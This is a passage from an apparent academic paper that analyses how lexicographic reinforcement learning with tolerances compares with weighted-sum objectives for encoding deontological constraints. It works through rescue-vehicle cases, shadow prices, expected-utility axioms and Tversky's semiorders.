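A lexicographic learner works in a similar order, finding the lowest V and fixing the limit before it compares benefits. If the tolerance is small, the limit excludes most ways of gaining benefit through extra risk. In the earlier choice among three routes, the tolerance of 0.005 and a scaled threshold of 1,000 lead to the same decision. The main road saves 1,500 more people than the ring road for each additional bystander it can be expected to kill, so it meets the threshold. Switching from the main road to the market street saves only about 85 more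 people for each additional expected killing, so it falls short. When the risks are modest and the benefits are in proportion to them, an observer might not be able to tell the two agents apart.

Both approaches have a default priority and permit some departures from it, but so do many other rules. A moderate deontologist allows departures in emergencies, however grave the infringement, whereas a tolerance allows them whenever the extra risk is small, even if little is at stake.

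Cook's own standard counts against equating the tolerance with a threshold. He says that a constraint would not be very important to a theory if trivially bad consequences could justify infringing it. Within the tolerance they can, since a thousandth of a life is enough in case 1. The constraint has complete priority outside the tolerance and none inside it, whereas Cook describes a constraint that always carries great weight.

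### An absolute rule with room for risk

Absolutists also need to say how their constraints apply under risk, and Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* explains why this is difficult. If any chance of infringing a constraint makes an act impermissible, then no act is permissible, because every act carries some chance. If an act is impermissible only when it is certain to infringe the constraint, the constraint never applies in practice. One intermediate position, known as Moral Certainty, forbids an act when the probability of an infringement is above a fixed level. This risk threshold concerns how likely the infringement is, while a stakes threshold concerns how much good the infringement would do.

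An absolutist with a risk threshold of 0.01 would allow the journeys in cases 1 and 2 and forbid those in cases 3 and 4. The tolerance gives the same verdicts on the same basis, since neither rule's exclusions depend on an act's benefit. Lee-Stronach makes this a defining feature of a moral constraint: whether an act is absolutely prohibited depends on how wrongful it is, whatever good it does. The filter excluded crossing the flooded crossroads at full speed regardless of the eight lives at stake. On this reading, a designer who adds a tolerance to make an absolutist agent more moderate has built an absolutist agent that accepts small risks.

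The fit is imperfect because a risk threshold is fixed, while a tolerance is relative to the best available option. Suppose crowds fill every road and the vehicle is already moving, so its only options have a V of 0.050 and 0.051. A risk threshold of 0.01 forbids both, whereas a tolerance always permits at least one. Lee-Stronach proves that any theory with a fixed limit of this kind conflicts with a principle he calls Moral Dominance, which holds that if two acts are equally good and one is less wrongful, then in a forced choice between them only the less wrongful one is permissible. Absolutists can accept a relative rule. Lee-Stronach notes that they could, for example, prohibit every act that fails to minimise wrongfulness.

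But the tolerance conflicts with Moral Dominance in another way. If two routes each save five people, one with a V of 0.001 and the other with a V of 0.005, both pass the filter and tie on B, so the vehicle may take the more dangerous one. A strict order would exclude it. The designer could use V again to break ties on B, but the vehicle would still take the more dangerous route if it saved 5.001 people.

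Lee-Stronach also suggests a moral reason to give constraints this kind of priority: the value of doing good may depend on not doing wrong to achieve it. If someone tortures a child to secure the happiness of a whole society, that happiness gives the act little or no moral value. This would explain why benefits stop counting outside the limit. But it would also mean that saving millions of people does little or nothing to justify what Janik does. A moderate deontologist has to reject this, because they think only the lives he saves justify his act.

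Even so, an absolutist can be more sensitive to the size of the benefit than the tolerance is. Lee-Stronach describes a second version in which each additional good counts for less, and the total never reaches the value of respecting the constraint. Suppose a killing counts as 1,000 and no number of lives saved can count for more than 900. The vehicle then refuses case 4, because 900 is less than 1,000. It accepts case 2, because the risk counts as only 5 and a hundred lives count for far more. It refuses cases 1 and 3. This absolutist still lets the million die but does not endanger a bystander for a thousandth of a life.

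### Breaking a rule now to avoid breaking it twice

The comparison so far has covered single choices, but a learner minimises the total number of violations it expects over a whole course of action. This creates a problem even when the tolerance is zero.

Suppose a man has set two traps, each of which will kill an innocent person tomorrow. He now regrets it, but he can get the key to disarm them only by killing an innocent guard today. He will have killed two people if he spares the guard and one if he doesn't. An agent that minimises V has to kill the guard at any tolerance below 1, because killing him gives a V of 1 and sparing him gives a V of 2.

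Many deontologists would say that he may not kill the guard. An absolutist forbids it, and a moderate would think that two lives fall far below the threshold. Because V counts only the agent's own violations, it keeps the agent from killing one person to stop someone else from killing two. But it doesn't keep the agent from killing one person to avoid killing two others itself. Tenenbaum says that reducing the number of violations is not why deontologists of the kind he defends follow moral rules. The rule against killing applies to each act of killing. He asks why, if the aim were to prevent a certain kind of event, it would matter so much that the killing was one's own, or that it happened now and not later.

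Minimising violations is less objectionable when the agent can't avoid one. If the brakes fail and the vehicle can only steer towards one person or two, most people would want it to steer towards the one. Minimising violations is objectionable when the agent commits one violation in order to prevent later ones.

Discounting changes the result, but for no moral reason. With γ at 0.9, a killing now counts as 1 and two killings n steps later count as 2 × 0.9ⁿ. The agent kills the guard if the traps will go off within six steps and spares him if they will go off in seven. If a designer instead counted only violations that the current action commits, nothing in the primary objective would stop the vehicle from speeding towards a crossing where it could no longer avoid hitting someone.

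### What the agent may do and what it must do

After the filter, the learner must take the remaining action with the highest B, so no action is permissible but optional. Alexander describes killing past the threshold as "permissible or mandatory". If it is only permissible, Janik may kill the bystander but does nothing wrong if he refuses. An agent that maximises a weighted sum would have to kill her. The tolerance has its own difficulty in case 1, where the vehicle must set out and endanger a bystander for almost no benefit.

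A designer could treat every action that passes the filter as permitted and let a person choose among them. This would remove the requirement, but it would still permit the journey in case 1 and forbid the one in case 4.

Giving optional actions equal scores does not work either. Tenenbaum mentions a view, common among deontologists, about someone who could go out to dinner, save one person or save two. This person may save one instead of going to dinner, and may go to dinner instead of saving two, but if they are going to save people, they may not save one instead of two. If two actions score equally whenever the person may do either, then saving one scores the same as dinner, and dinner the same as saving two. Saving one would then have to score the same as saving two, but it must also score less, because the person may not choose it over saving two. The same problem arises past the threshold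 if Janik may refuse to kill. He may refuse or kill one bystander when killing her would save a million people, and likewise when it would save two million. But if he is going to kill her and could save either number, he should save the two million.

Some moral latitude does resemble a slack on the secondary objective. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, a boater can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning. The chance of arriving in time is 98 per cent for the right-hand bay and 97 per cent for the left. Tenenbaum finds it intuitive that the boater may flip a coin to give each group a fair chance. A learner that maximises B always chooses the right-hand bay, because the expected number of people saved is 2.94 there and 2.91 in the other. With a slack of 0.03 on B, it could choose either.

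But Tenenbaum thinks the coin flip stays permissible however many people are in the bays. With twenty in each, the difference is 0.2 lives, and with a thousand it is ten. A slack of ten lives would let the boater leave all six people to drown in the original case. A slack of slightly more than 1 per cent of the best result would permit the coin flip for bays of any size. But it would also let a rescuer save 10,100 people when the alternative was certain to save 10,200, and Tenenbaum doubts that anyone who accepts the coin flip must accept that too.

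## Does a tolerance bring trade-offs back?

Wray and colleagues added slack to allow trade-offs, such as accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Slack limits the risk in such a trade-off but sets no minimum for the saving.

A weighted sum would also have allowed trade-offs. Wray and colleagues objected that weights are hard to choose, since many policies are defensible and there is often no clear way to prefer one. A driver can more easily allow ten extra seconds than say how many seconds of delay are worth a minute without driving. Still, a driver who allows ten seconds has implicitly accepted an exchange rate, which anyone who knows the roads can work out. In one town the ten seconds might save ten minutes at the wheel, and in another only half a minute.

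### The price implied by a tolerance

The Lagrangian for a whole-policy tolerance has the same form as the penalised score in Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method, with a multiplier λ that charges the agent for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = B(π) − λ [ V(π) − V* − δ ]

Let B*(δ) be the greatest benefit the agent can obtain with a tolerance of δ. Once λ has settled,

λ = dB*/dδ.

This slope is the shadow price, the extra benefit per unit of tolerance that the agent would gain if the designer loosened the tolerance slightly. Since V* and δ are fixed, a policy that maximises L also maximises B − λV, which is a weighted sum with λ as its weight. An agent at its limit therefore acts as if each violation reduced the benefit by λ units, even though nobody chose the value of λ. This holds only if the agent may randomise between policies, because otherwise B* can rise in jumps, where it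 has no slope.

Miura and colleagues give an example in which a traveller can take either of two paths to a goal. The upper path has a primary cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the lower path has the reverse. With a tolerance of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path 30 per cent of the time, which reduces the average secondary cost from 1 to 0.7.

In moral terms, suppose the lower path is sure to involve a violation and brings a benefit b. An agent that takes this path with probability p has V = p and B = pb. The tolerance requires p ≤ δ, so the greatest possible B is δb. The shadow price is the slope of δb with respect to δ, which is b, and in the original example b is 1.

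If the benefit rises from 1 to 1,000, the agent still takes the lower path 30 per cent of the time, because b does not appear in the limit on p, but the shadow price rises to 1,000. An agent with a fixed weight of 500 would instead never take the lower path for a benefit of 1 and always take it for a benefit of 1,000. A tolerance fixes the quantity of violations and lets their price vary, as a cap on a pollutant does, while a weight works like a tax, fixing the price and letting the quantity vary.

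The rescue vehicle's three routes also have shadow prices if the vehicle may randomise between them. At tolerances below 0.002, the shadow price is 1,500 lives per killing, because extra tolerance lets the vehicle take the main road more often instead of the ring road. Between 0.002 and 0.049 it is about 85, because the vehicle replaces trips on the main road with trips on the market street. Above 0.049 it is zero, because the vehicle takes the market street every time. The weighted-sum vehicle switched routes at the same weights, 1,500 and about 85. So a designer who set the tolerance at 0.005 also accepted, at the margin, one killing for about every 85 additional lives saved.

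That rate depends on the flood as well as on the designer. If the market street led to 60 stranded people instead of nine, the vehicle would still use it in about 6 per cent of emergencies, but the shadow price would rise to about 1,170. By contrast, a vehicle with a weight of 500 would switch from the main road to the market street altogether.

With a tolerance, the number of lives the vehicle gives up to avoid a killing changes with each new set of routes. This fits moderate deontology poorly. Cook thinks the stringency of a constraint is intrinsic to it, so the number of lives that would justify a killing shouldn't change just because more people live beyond the market.

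The shadow price is zero whenever a vehicle has not used up its tolerance. This was true in the first of the four earlier cases, where the vehicle set out even though it would save only a fifth of a life per expected killing. In the fourth case it stayed parked, even though setting out would have saved a million people per killing. No one who set a price deliberately would set out in the first case and stay parked in the fourth.

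### Choices that no weight can reproduce

Wray and colleagues state in Proposition 6 that the best policy in a lexicographic model may not be the best policy under any weighted sum of the same rewards. This seems to show that their model does more than implicitly assign each reward a fixed weight.

The proof uses two separate pairs of states. In each state the agent can stay where it is or leave for the other state in the pair. Rewards such as the following would produce the behaviour they describe:

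| State | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | Objective that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₄ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the two weights add up to 1. Between s₁ and s₂, an agent prefers s₁ if it puts more than a third of the weight on objective 1 and s₂ if it puts less, so it is willing to stay in either state only if that weight is exactly a third. For s₃ and s₄, the weight must be exactly two thirds. No weighted sum meets both conditions, so none leads the agent to stay in all four states. The lexicographic agent does stay in all four, because each state offers a reward on the objective that comes first there.

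All the slacks in this example are zero, so the result comes entirely from giving different states different priority orders. If objective 1 came first in every state, the agent would end up in s₁ and s₃, and so would an agent with any weight above two thirds on objective 1. Proposition 6 is correct, but it doesn't show that slack can do anything that weighting the objectives can't, because it compares an agent whose priorities change from state to state with one whose weights stay the same.

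An example with a single order is easy to construct, though. Suppose roadworks make the main road worse, so that it has a V of 0.020 and saves three people, while the ring road and the market street stay as they were. A vehicle with a tolerance of 0.02 that must commit to one route takes the main road. No weight leads to that choice, because the main road beats the ring road only at weights below about 53, and the market street beats the main road at any weight below 200.

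This probably doesn't count in favour of the tolerance. The vehicle takes 20 times the risk of the ring road to save one more person. By choosing at random between the ring road and the market street, it could save an average of 4.7 people at the same risk as the main road. Tolerances and weights differ much less if the vehicle may randomise. In the example with two paths, a weight of 1 makes both paths equally good, so every way of dividing the trips between them ties for best. The weighted sum allows the 30 per cent policy but doesn't rank it above the others. Miura and colleagues conclude that methods which look only for policies without randomisation, including linear weighting, cannot in general find the best policy under a tolerance.

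Speed is not much of a reason to use weights either. On Wray and colleagues' New York road map, a weighted planner took about 14,500 seconds and their lexicographic planner took about 16,200.

### Three attempts at a repair

A fixed tolerance gives the wrong answers in the first and fourth cases, so a designer might try to change it. The table compares three changes with a moral threshold of 1,000 lives per killing. As before, the vehicle can stay parked or set out.

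| Rule | Case 1: V = 0.005, B = 0.001 | Case 2: V = 0.005, B = 100 | Case 3: V = 1, B = 100 | Case 4: V = 1, B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral threshold, scaled by risk | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Fixed tolerance of 0.01 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tolerance of B/1,000 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Catastrophes first, then a tolerance of 0.01 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
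| Cap of 0.01 with a price of 1,000 inside it | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

The most direct change is to make the tolerance grow with the stakes, letting the vehicle set out whenever V ≤ B/T, where T is the moral threshold. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a tolerance function allows this, since the function may depend on the estimated benefit. The rule gives the right answer in all four cases, but it is equivalent to the scaled threshold. It therefore agrees with a weighted sum that has T as its weight when the choice is between setting out and staying parked.

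Philosophers have noticed a similar result for moderate views on which the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a view is perhaps "extensionally equivalent" to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts, meaning that both permit and forbid the same acts, even if for different reasons. The inequality shows how this can happen when V counts only the agent's own killings.

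With more than two options, the growing tolerance and the weighted sum can lead to different choices, and the tolerance leads to the worse one. In the earlier example, plan A kills one bystander and saves 999,000 people, while plan B kills 50 and saves a million. Suppose there is also a plan C, which kills 1,000 and saves 1,000,001. All three pass the test V ≤ B/1,000, so a lexicographic learner chooses plan C because it saves the most people, even though it kills 950 more than plan B to save one more.

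The Stanford entry says that moderate deontologists have not settled how to reason once the stakes pass the threshold. They might calculate as plain consequentialists do, or continue to give extra weight to what the agent does. An agent using either method would reject plan C. To avoid plan C, the designer has to count V again after the filter, but counting it with weight T produces a weighted sum that makes the filter redundant.

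**A separate tier for catastrophes.** A designer could instead keep the fixed tolerance and make the vehicle's first priority minimising the chance of a catastrophe, say any event that kills at least 1,000 people. In case 4, staying parked makes a catastrophe certain and setting out prevents it, so the vehicle sets out whatever the value of V. The other cases involve no catastrophe, so the vehicle decides them as before and still endangers a bystander for almost nothing in case 1. Reducing the tolerance on V to zero would correct that, but the vehicle would then refuse to save a hundred people in case 2.

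The new tier also has the fault that led Wray and colleagues to add slack. If it is strict, reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 0.0100 to 0.0099 takes priority over avoiding hundreds of killings. Many large decisions will change that chance slightly, so the constraint would often have no effect. The designer could give the top tier a tolerance too, say 0.001. Suppose a million people are at risk. The vehicle won't kill anyone to reduce the chance of their deaths by 0.0009, which would save 900 people on average. But it will kill even 900 bystanders, if there is no other way, to reduce that chance by 0.0011, which would save 1,100 on average. The number of killings makes no difference in the top tier because V plays no part there.

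Another way to put catastrophes first is to reverse the priority order in an emergency. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a planner whose priority order depends on context. Its example is a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas, travel time first on highways, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in construction zones. The contexts are also ranked, and this ranking determines which order applies when a stretch of road belongs to two of them. A designer could give the rescue vehicle an emergency context that applies when at least a thousand lives are at stake and puts B before V.

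Their planner first works out a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then combines the policies. The combined policy can make the agent move back and forth endlessly, because the policy for one context directs it out of an area and the policy for the next directs it back. The planner detects this by checking whether the agent can still reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the planner revises the policies for the lower-ranked contexts. Without this step, Rustagi and colleagues found conflict rates from about 7 per cent in a simulated taxi task to 34 per cent in a warehouse. With this step, they found no conflicts, and the agent always reached its goal.

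These results depend on telling the agent which context applies where. When the planner had to infer this from ten expert demonstrations, the taxi reached its goal in only about 63 per cent of trials. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that had to decide for itself whether an emergency justified killing someone. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing contexts and assigning priorities to them raises ethical as well as technical questions.

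They also judge each method by its worst score on any single objective. This suits their aim of balancing objectives, and their planner did better by this measure than the weighted methods they tested. But the measure treats all objectives as equally important, whereas a priority order ranks some above others. A planner that put pedestrians first could score worse for arriving late. Within each context, the order is strict, so no gain on one objective makes up for any loss on a higher one, and trade-offs enter only through the boundaries between contexts.

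The designer could also keep the limit V ≤ V* + δ but have the vehicle maximise B − wV within it, instead of B alone. With a cap of 0.01 and a weight w of 1,000, the vehicle refuses case 1, because the benefit is too small for the risk, and accepts case 2. It still refuses case 4, because no benefit can justify exceeding the cap. Raising the cap to 1 would let it save the million, but then only the weight would prevent it from killing one person to save a hundred.

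This arrangement would suit an absolutist who tolerates small risks but wants a good reason for each one. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* proposes something similar for Kantians, who hold that persons differ fundamentally in value from things and need to explain how anyone who respects this difference can take ordinary risks. It introduces a category of "morally insignificant risk", within which a person may accept some risk to dignity for a material benefit.

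A fixed tolerance fits the word "insignificant" better than a priced cap, because an insignificant risk presumably needs no benefit to outweigh it. But small risks add up, and many journeys like the one in case 1 would together kill more people than they saved. Weighing risks against benefits within the cap prevents this, but it also sets a rate for trading risks to people against other goods, which a Kantian may not want.

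The designer can combine the priced cap with the tier for catastrophes. The vehicle then gives the right answer in all four cases, and its rule is not a weighted sum. Suppose it could save 50 people by running a 2 per cent risk of killing someone. If one killing counts as much as 1,000 lives, the risk counts as much as 20 lives, and a weighted sum favours going. The combined rule forbids it, since the risk is over the cap and 50 deaths are not a catastrophe. Tenenbaum, who treats trivial risks, endangerment and killing as different kinds of act with separate rules, might prefer this structure to a single weight. However, the combined rule needs at least three numbers, and its top tier still has trouble with small changes in the chance of a catastrophe.

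### Is it wrong for a deontologist to trade off?

All three repairs add trade-offs, which would be a fault if deontology excluded them. Smilansky (2003) argues in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* that it does, because a deontology, as usually understood, has to be overriding. His example is a city that terrorists will destroy unless someone punishes an innocent person. He says that punishing that person may be the right decision, but that nobody can reach that decision as a deontologist. He therefore calls moderate deontologists pluralists.

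Smilansky does not claim that pluralists reach the wrong verdict, so a designer who wanted the vehicle to set out in case 4 could accept the pluralist label and change nothing. He thinks the label matters because calling such a view deontology hides how pluralist common-sense morality is. Cook, by contrast, thinks that calling it pluralism would hide how strict common-sense morality is about using good consequences to justify wrongdoing.

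Cook's defence is compatible with moderate deontologists making trade-offs. The ratio of 50 to 1 that he takes from Nagel is an exchange rate, and an agent that maximised B − 50V would apply it. He rejects only a low rate. The rescue vehicle with a tolerance of 0.005 meets this standard at the margin between the main road and the market street, where it gives up 85 lives to avoid a killing. It fails whenever it has unused tolerance, because it then gives up nothing to avoid a killing.

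Johnson goes further and argues that the reason to save the other lives is itself deontological. Respect for a person's dignity limits how others may treat that person, but she thinks it also requires people to consider everyone whom their actions or inaction will affect. Janik's reason to save millions and his reason not to kill the bystander would then both come from respect for dignity. If she is right, an exchange between V and B need not be a concession to consequentialism.

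Cook and Johnson also think that overriding a constraint can call for regret or remorse. For Cook, punishing the innocent person remains intrinsically wrong even if saving the city outweighs the wrong, so regret and reparations may be appropriate afterwards. Johnson denies that the act is wrong but agrees that it calls for a special kind of remorse. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars. In this version of his case, Janik kills one person to save 10,001, so each saves a net 10,000. We would admire Claudia if she acted with pride and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik's character if he did the same.

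If a killing counts the same as any other death, Claudia and Janik both score 10,000. If it counts as 1,000 deaths, Janik scores 9,001, which is also what he would score if he had killed nobody and saved 9,001 people. A single total therefore loses the difference that concerns Johnson. An agent that stores V and B separately at least has a record of the killing, which its operators could use to decide when they owe someone an apology or compensation. This is a reason to keep two objectives, but it doesn't favour a tolerance over a weight, since an agent can keep both figures and still choose by their weighted sum.

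An obvious objection to Cook is that if infringing a constraint is always wrong to some degree, even past the threshold, then letting people die should also be wrong to some degree, even below it. Cook replies that his theory is deontological at its core, so consequences acquire normative significance only once they pass the threshold. That makes his view resemble a filter, which excludes some benefits. But the reply fits awkwardly with a ratio of 50 to 1, because if 50 deaths can outweigh the constraint and 49 can't, the first 49 must count for something. Cook does say that consequences always count towards a threshold, but then it is unclear why they have no normative significance until they reach it.

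Moore's account avoids this problem. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he answers Alexander's complaint that thresholds are arbitrary additions meant to save deontology from counterexamples. Moore thinks we should first ask how a constraint defeats good consequences in everyday situations, and he answers that the most stringent obligation prevails. The same principle applies above the threshold, where the obligation to prevent the disaster has become the more stringent one. On this account, the surgeon's five patients do count in favour of killing the healthy one, but not nearly enough to justify it.

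This suggests weighing at every level of stakes, so a weighted sum represents it better than a filter. The Stanford entry also describes a rival idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a norm gives a reason of its own and also excludes other reasons, which lose their normal force. A lexicographic filter excludes benefits in much the same way, as it did with the eight lives at the flooded crossroads.

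These accounts differ in how easily they explain a threshold. If constraints exclude benefits, it is puzzling that the excluded benefits should count once there are enough of them. If constraints outweigh benefits, a threshold is just the point where the benefits become large enough to outweigh the constraint. But the Stanford entry warns that simply weighing constraints against the general good can remove what makes them distinctive. A tolerance doesn't fit either account well, because outside the limit it excludes benefits that Moore would weigh, and inside the limit it ignores violations that both he and Raz would count.

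Moore recognises that his account needs to define stringency independently of which obligation wins, since otherwise his principle explains nothing. A weight of 1,000 doesn't supply that definition, because it only specifies how much stronger the duty not to kill is than the duty to save, not why.

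## Are choices made with a tolerance consistent?

A vehicle with a tolerance can make inconsistent choices. Its preference between two routes can depend on whether a third is open, and its preferences can run in a circle. Neither problem arises for a vehicle that maximises B − 1,000V.

### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, under which a single number can represent an agent's preferences. The agent chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a journey with a 2 per cent chance of killing someone and a 98 per cent chance of saving ten people is a lottery.

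Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that have the same chance of heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the coin that gives an apple, however likely heads is. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

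An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A weighted sum meets this condition if the utility of an outcome is the number of lives saved minus w for each killing.

Some of the axioms are easier to doubt than others. Bowling and colleagues mention that independence once seemed so unlikely that it made people sceptical of the whole theory. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports the view that economists have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave.

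### Giving up continuity

A strict lexicographic order violates only continuity. Saving ten people at no risk is better than saving two at no risk, which is better than killing a bystander. Continuity implies that some mixture of saving ten and killing the bystander is exactly as good as saving two. Under a strict order no mixture is, because any chance of the killing makes it worse than saving two, and removing that chance entirely makes it better.

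In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that if an agent satisfies the three axioms other than continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities, and the agent compares their expected values in lexicographic order. In the version that Blume and colleagues give, the list never needs as many entries as there are possible outcomes. Conversely, any agent that compares expected utilities in this order satisfies the three axioms. The theorem doesn't fix the scale of the utilities, so a gap of 0.01 between two first entries means nothing until someone chooses the units.

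The theorem also does not specify what the entries stand for. Blume and colleagues describe an early two-entry example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive a similar pair from an axiom they call Safety First. They assume an outcome so bad that adding even a tiny chance of it to a safe lottery makes the result worse than every safe lottery. They keep the continuity axiom for choices between safe lotteries and the other three axioms for all choices.

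Each outcome then has a two-part utility. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has (−1, 0). The journey described above has an expected utility of (−0.02, 9.8), since it is unsafe 2 per cent of the time and saves ten people the other 98 per cent. The first entry is −V, where V is the probability of a violation. Staying parked has (0, 0), so it is preferred because its first entry is higher. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved the counterpart of this result for infinitely good outcomes, with Pascal's wager as his main historical example.

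The two-part utility is cruder than most deontologists would want. All unsafe outcomes have the same utility, so killing fifty people is no worse than killing one, and killing one to save a million is no better than killing one for nothing. When Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of events, nothing that happens after an unsafe event affects utility. A vehicle that had just killed someone would therefore have no reason to avoid killing a second person or to continue the rescue. Their more general theorem allows longer lists, which could distinguish degrees of harm, but the designer would have to say what the extra entries measure.

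### The same junction from two directions

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that under a strict order, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always a single policy, with no randomisation, that is optimal from every starting state. The agent can therefore choose its action from its current state alone. Their proof requires some discounting on every objective, but the chance of safety in the two-part utility is not discounted. Adding a slight discount would bring it within the theorem, but it would also treat later killings as slightly less bad.

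Unlike a strict lexicographic order, a constrained Markov decision process may require a policy that randomises, and the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the fact that a strict order violates only the continuity axiom, whereas a constrained problem also violates independence.

A tolerance on the whole policy creates a constrained problem with the bound V* + δ, so it has the same drawbacks. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent and two rescue vehicles are heading for the same junction. At the junction, each can take a safe road or cut through a market, which saves three more people but has a 0.8 per cent risk of killing someone. The vehicle from the east has a safe road to the junction. The vehicle from the west can also get there safely, or it can take a shortcut that saves ten more people but has a 0.6 per cent risk of killing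 someone.

The eastern vehicle cuts through the market, because 0.8 per cent is within its tolerance. The western vehicle uses the shortcut, and going through the market as well would bring its total to 1.4 per cent. It therefore takes the safe road from the junction unless it may randomise, in which case it goes through the market half the time, bringing its V to exactly 1 per cent. The two vehicles face the same options at the junction, but the right action depends on what each did earlier. Under a strict order both would take the safe road, and under a weighted sum both would take whichever road the weight favoured. A per-act tolerance also treats them alike, because it applies the same filter at the junction whatever came before.

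Not everyone regards the need to randomise as a defect. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of a creature whose best policy is to forage half the time. It treats biological drives as minimum requirements. These drives violate the independence axiom, which the paper takes as evidence that no single reward can represent them.

### Diluting a risk

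The violation of independence appears even in a single decision. Suppose the vehicle can stay parked, with V and B both at zero, or make a journey that has a V of 2 per cent and saves ten people on average. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the vehicle stays parked.

Now suppose the journey begins at a drawbridge near the garage. Half the time the bridge is up, and the vehicle comes straight back without helping or endangering anyone. With the drawbridge, setting out has a V of 1 per cent and a B of 5. That is just within the tolerance, so the vehicle sets out. The only change is a 50 per cent chance that the journey won't take place. By independence, an agent that prefers staying parked to the journey should also prefer staying parked to a 50 per cent chance of the journey.

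A weighted sum never leads to such a reversal. The journey scores 10 − 0.02w and the diluted journey 5 − 0.01w, which is half as much, so both are better than staying parked or neither is. A strict order is consistent too, because dividing a risk by any number never brings it to zero. With a tolerance, enough dilution makes any risk acceptable, so even a journey that was certain to kill someone would pass the filter if the bridge were up 99 per cent of the time.

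Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal for constrained problems. Their agent prefers A to B because A meets its constraint and B doesn't. When they mix each option equally with a third, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the agent prefers the mixture containing B because it brings more reward.

A tolerance doesn't restore continuity either. Suppose a gamble either saves a hundred people safely or kills a bystander and saves nobody. If the chance of the killing is 1 per cent, the gamble saves 99 people on average, and the vehicle prefers it to saving five people safely. If the chance is 1.1 per cent, the vehicle prefers to save the five. It isn't indifferent at any chance in between. Under a strict order, the same jump occurs at zero, where the agent is extremely sensitive to tiny risks. The tolerance moves the jump to 1 per cent.

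### Adding a safer route

Choices made with a tolerance can also violate transitivity. Suppose route x has a V of 0 and saves nobody, route y has a V of 0.8 per cent and saves five people, and route z has a V of 1.5 per cent and saves nine. The table shows which route a vehicle with a tolerance of 1 per cent chooses when different routes are open.

| Routes open | Lowest V | Highest V allowed | Routes allowed | Choice |
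|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 1% | x and y | y |
| y and z | 0.8% | 1.8% | y and z | z |
| x and z | 0 | 1% | x | x |
| x, y and z | 0 | 1% | x and y | y |

When only y and z are open, the vehicle takes z. When x is also open, it takes y, so adding a route it doesn't use changes its choice between the other two. In practice, the vehicle's behaviour could depend on whether a programmer had remembered to list "stay where you are" among the routes.

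The choices between pairs form a cycle, with y chosen over x, z over y, and x over z. If the navigation software compared the current route with one alternative at a time and switched whenever the alternative was better by this rule, it could go from x to y to z and back to x without ever settling. If it stopped after a fixed number of comparisons, the route would depend on the order in which it had considered the alternatives.

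An absolute level avoids the cycle. With a level of 1 per cent, x and y count as safe enough and z doesn't, whichever other routes are open, so the vehicle always ranks y first, x second and z last. The drawbridge would still cause a reversal, because a risk of 2 per cent exceeds the level and one of 1 per cent doesn't. Measuring the tolerance from the best available option guarantees that some route always passes, but it also makes the preferences circular.

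### Lexicographic semiorders

Psychologists and economists studied this pattern long before engineers added slack to learning agents. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a semiorder, in which one option counts as better than another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed amount. Smaller differences can add up, so x may not count as better than y, nor y as better than z, even though x counts as better than z.

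Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) combined this idea with a ranking of criteria to form a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer therefore hires the higher-scoring one, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. Tversky showed that this sensible-looking rule can produce a cycle among three applicants.

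He also tried to produce such cycles in people. He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, and showed the odds only as the coloured part of a disc. He expected some students to ignore small differences in the odds and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large. From 18 Harvard undergraduates he selected eight who seemed to choose this way, and tested them over five weeks. Six had circular preferences, and for five the pattern was statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had satisfied it.

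It is less clear how often people choose like this. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Still, anyone who does follow the rule can end up with circular preferences.

The employer in Tversky's example uses a threshold because the scores are noisy. Cycles that arise from such a threshold would disappear as the estimates improved and the tolerance shrank, but better estimates would not remove cycles if the tolerance represented a risk that someone was willing to accept.

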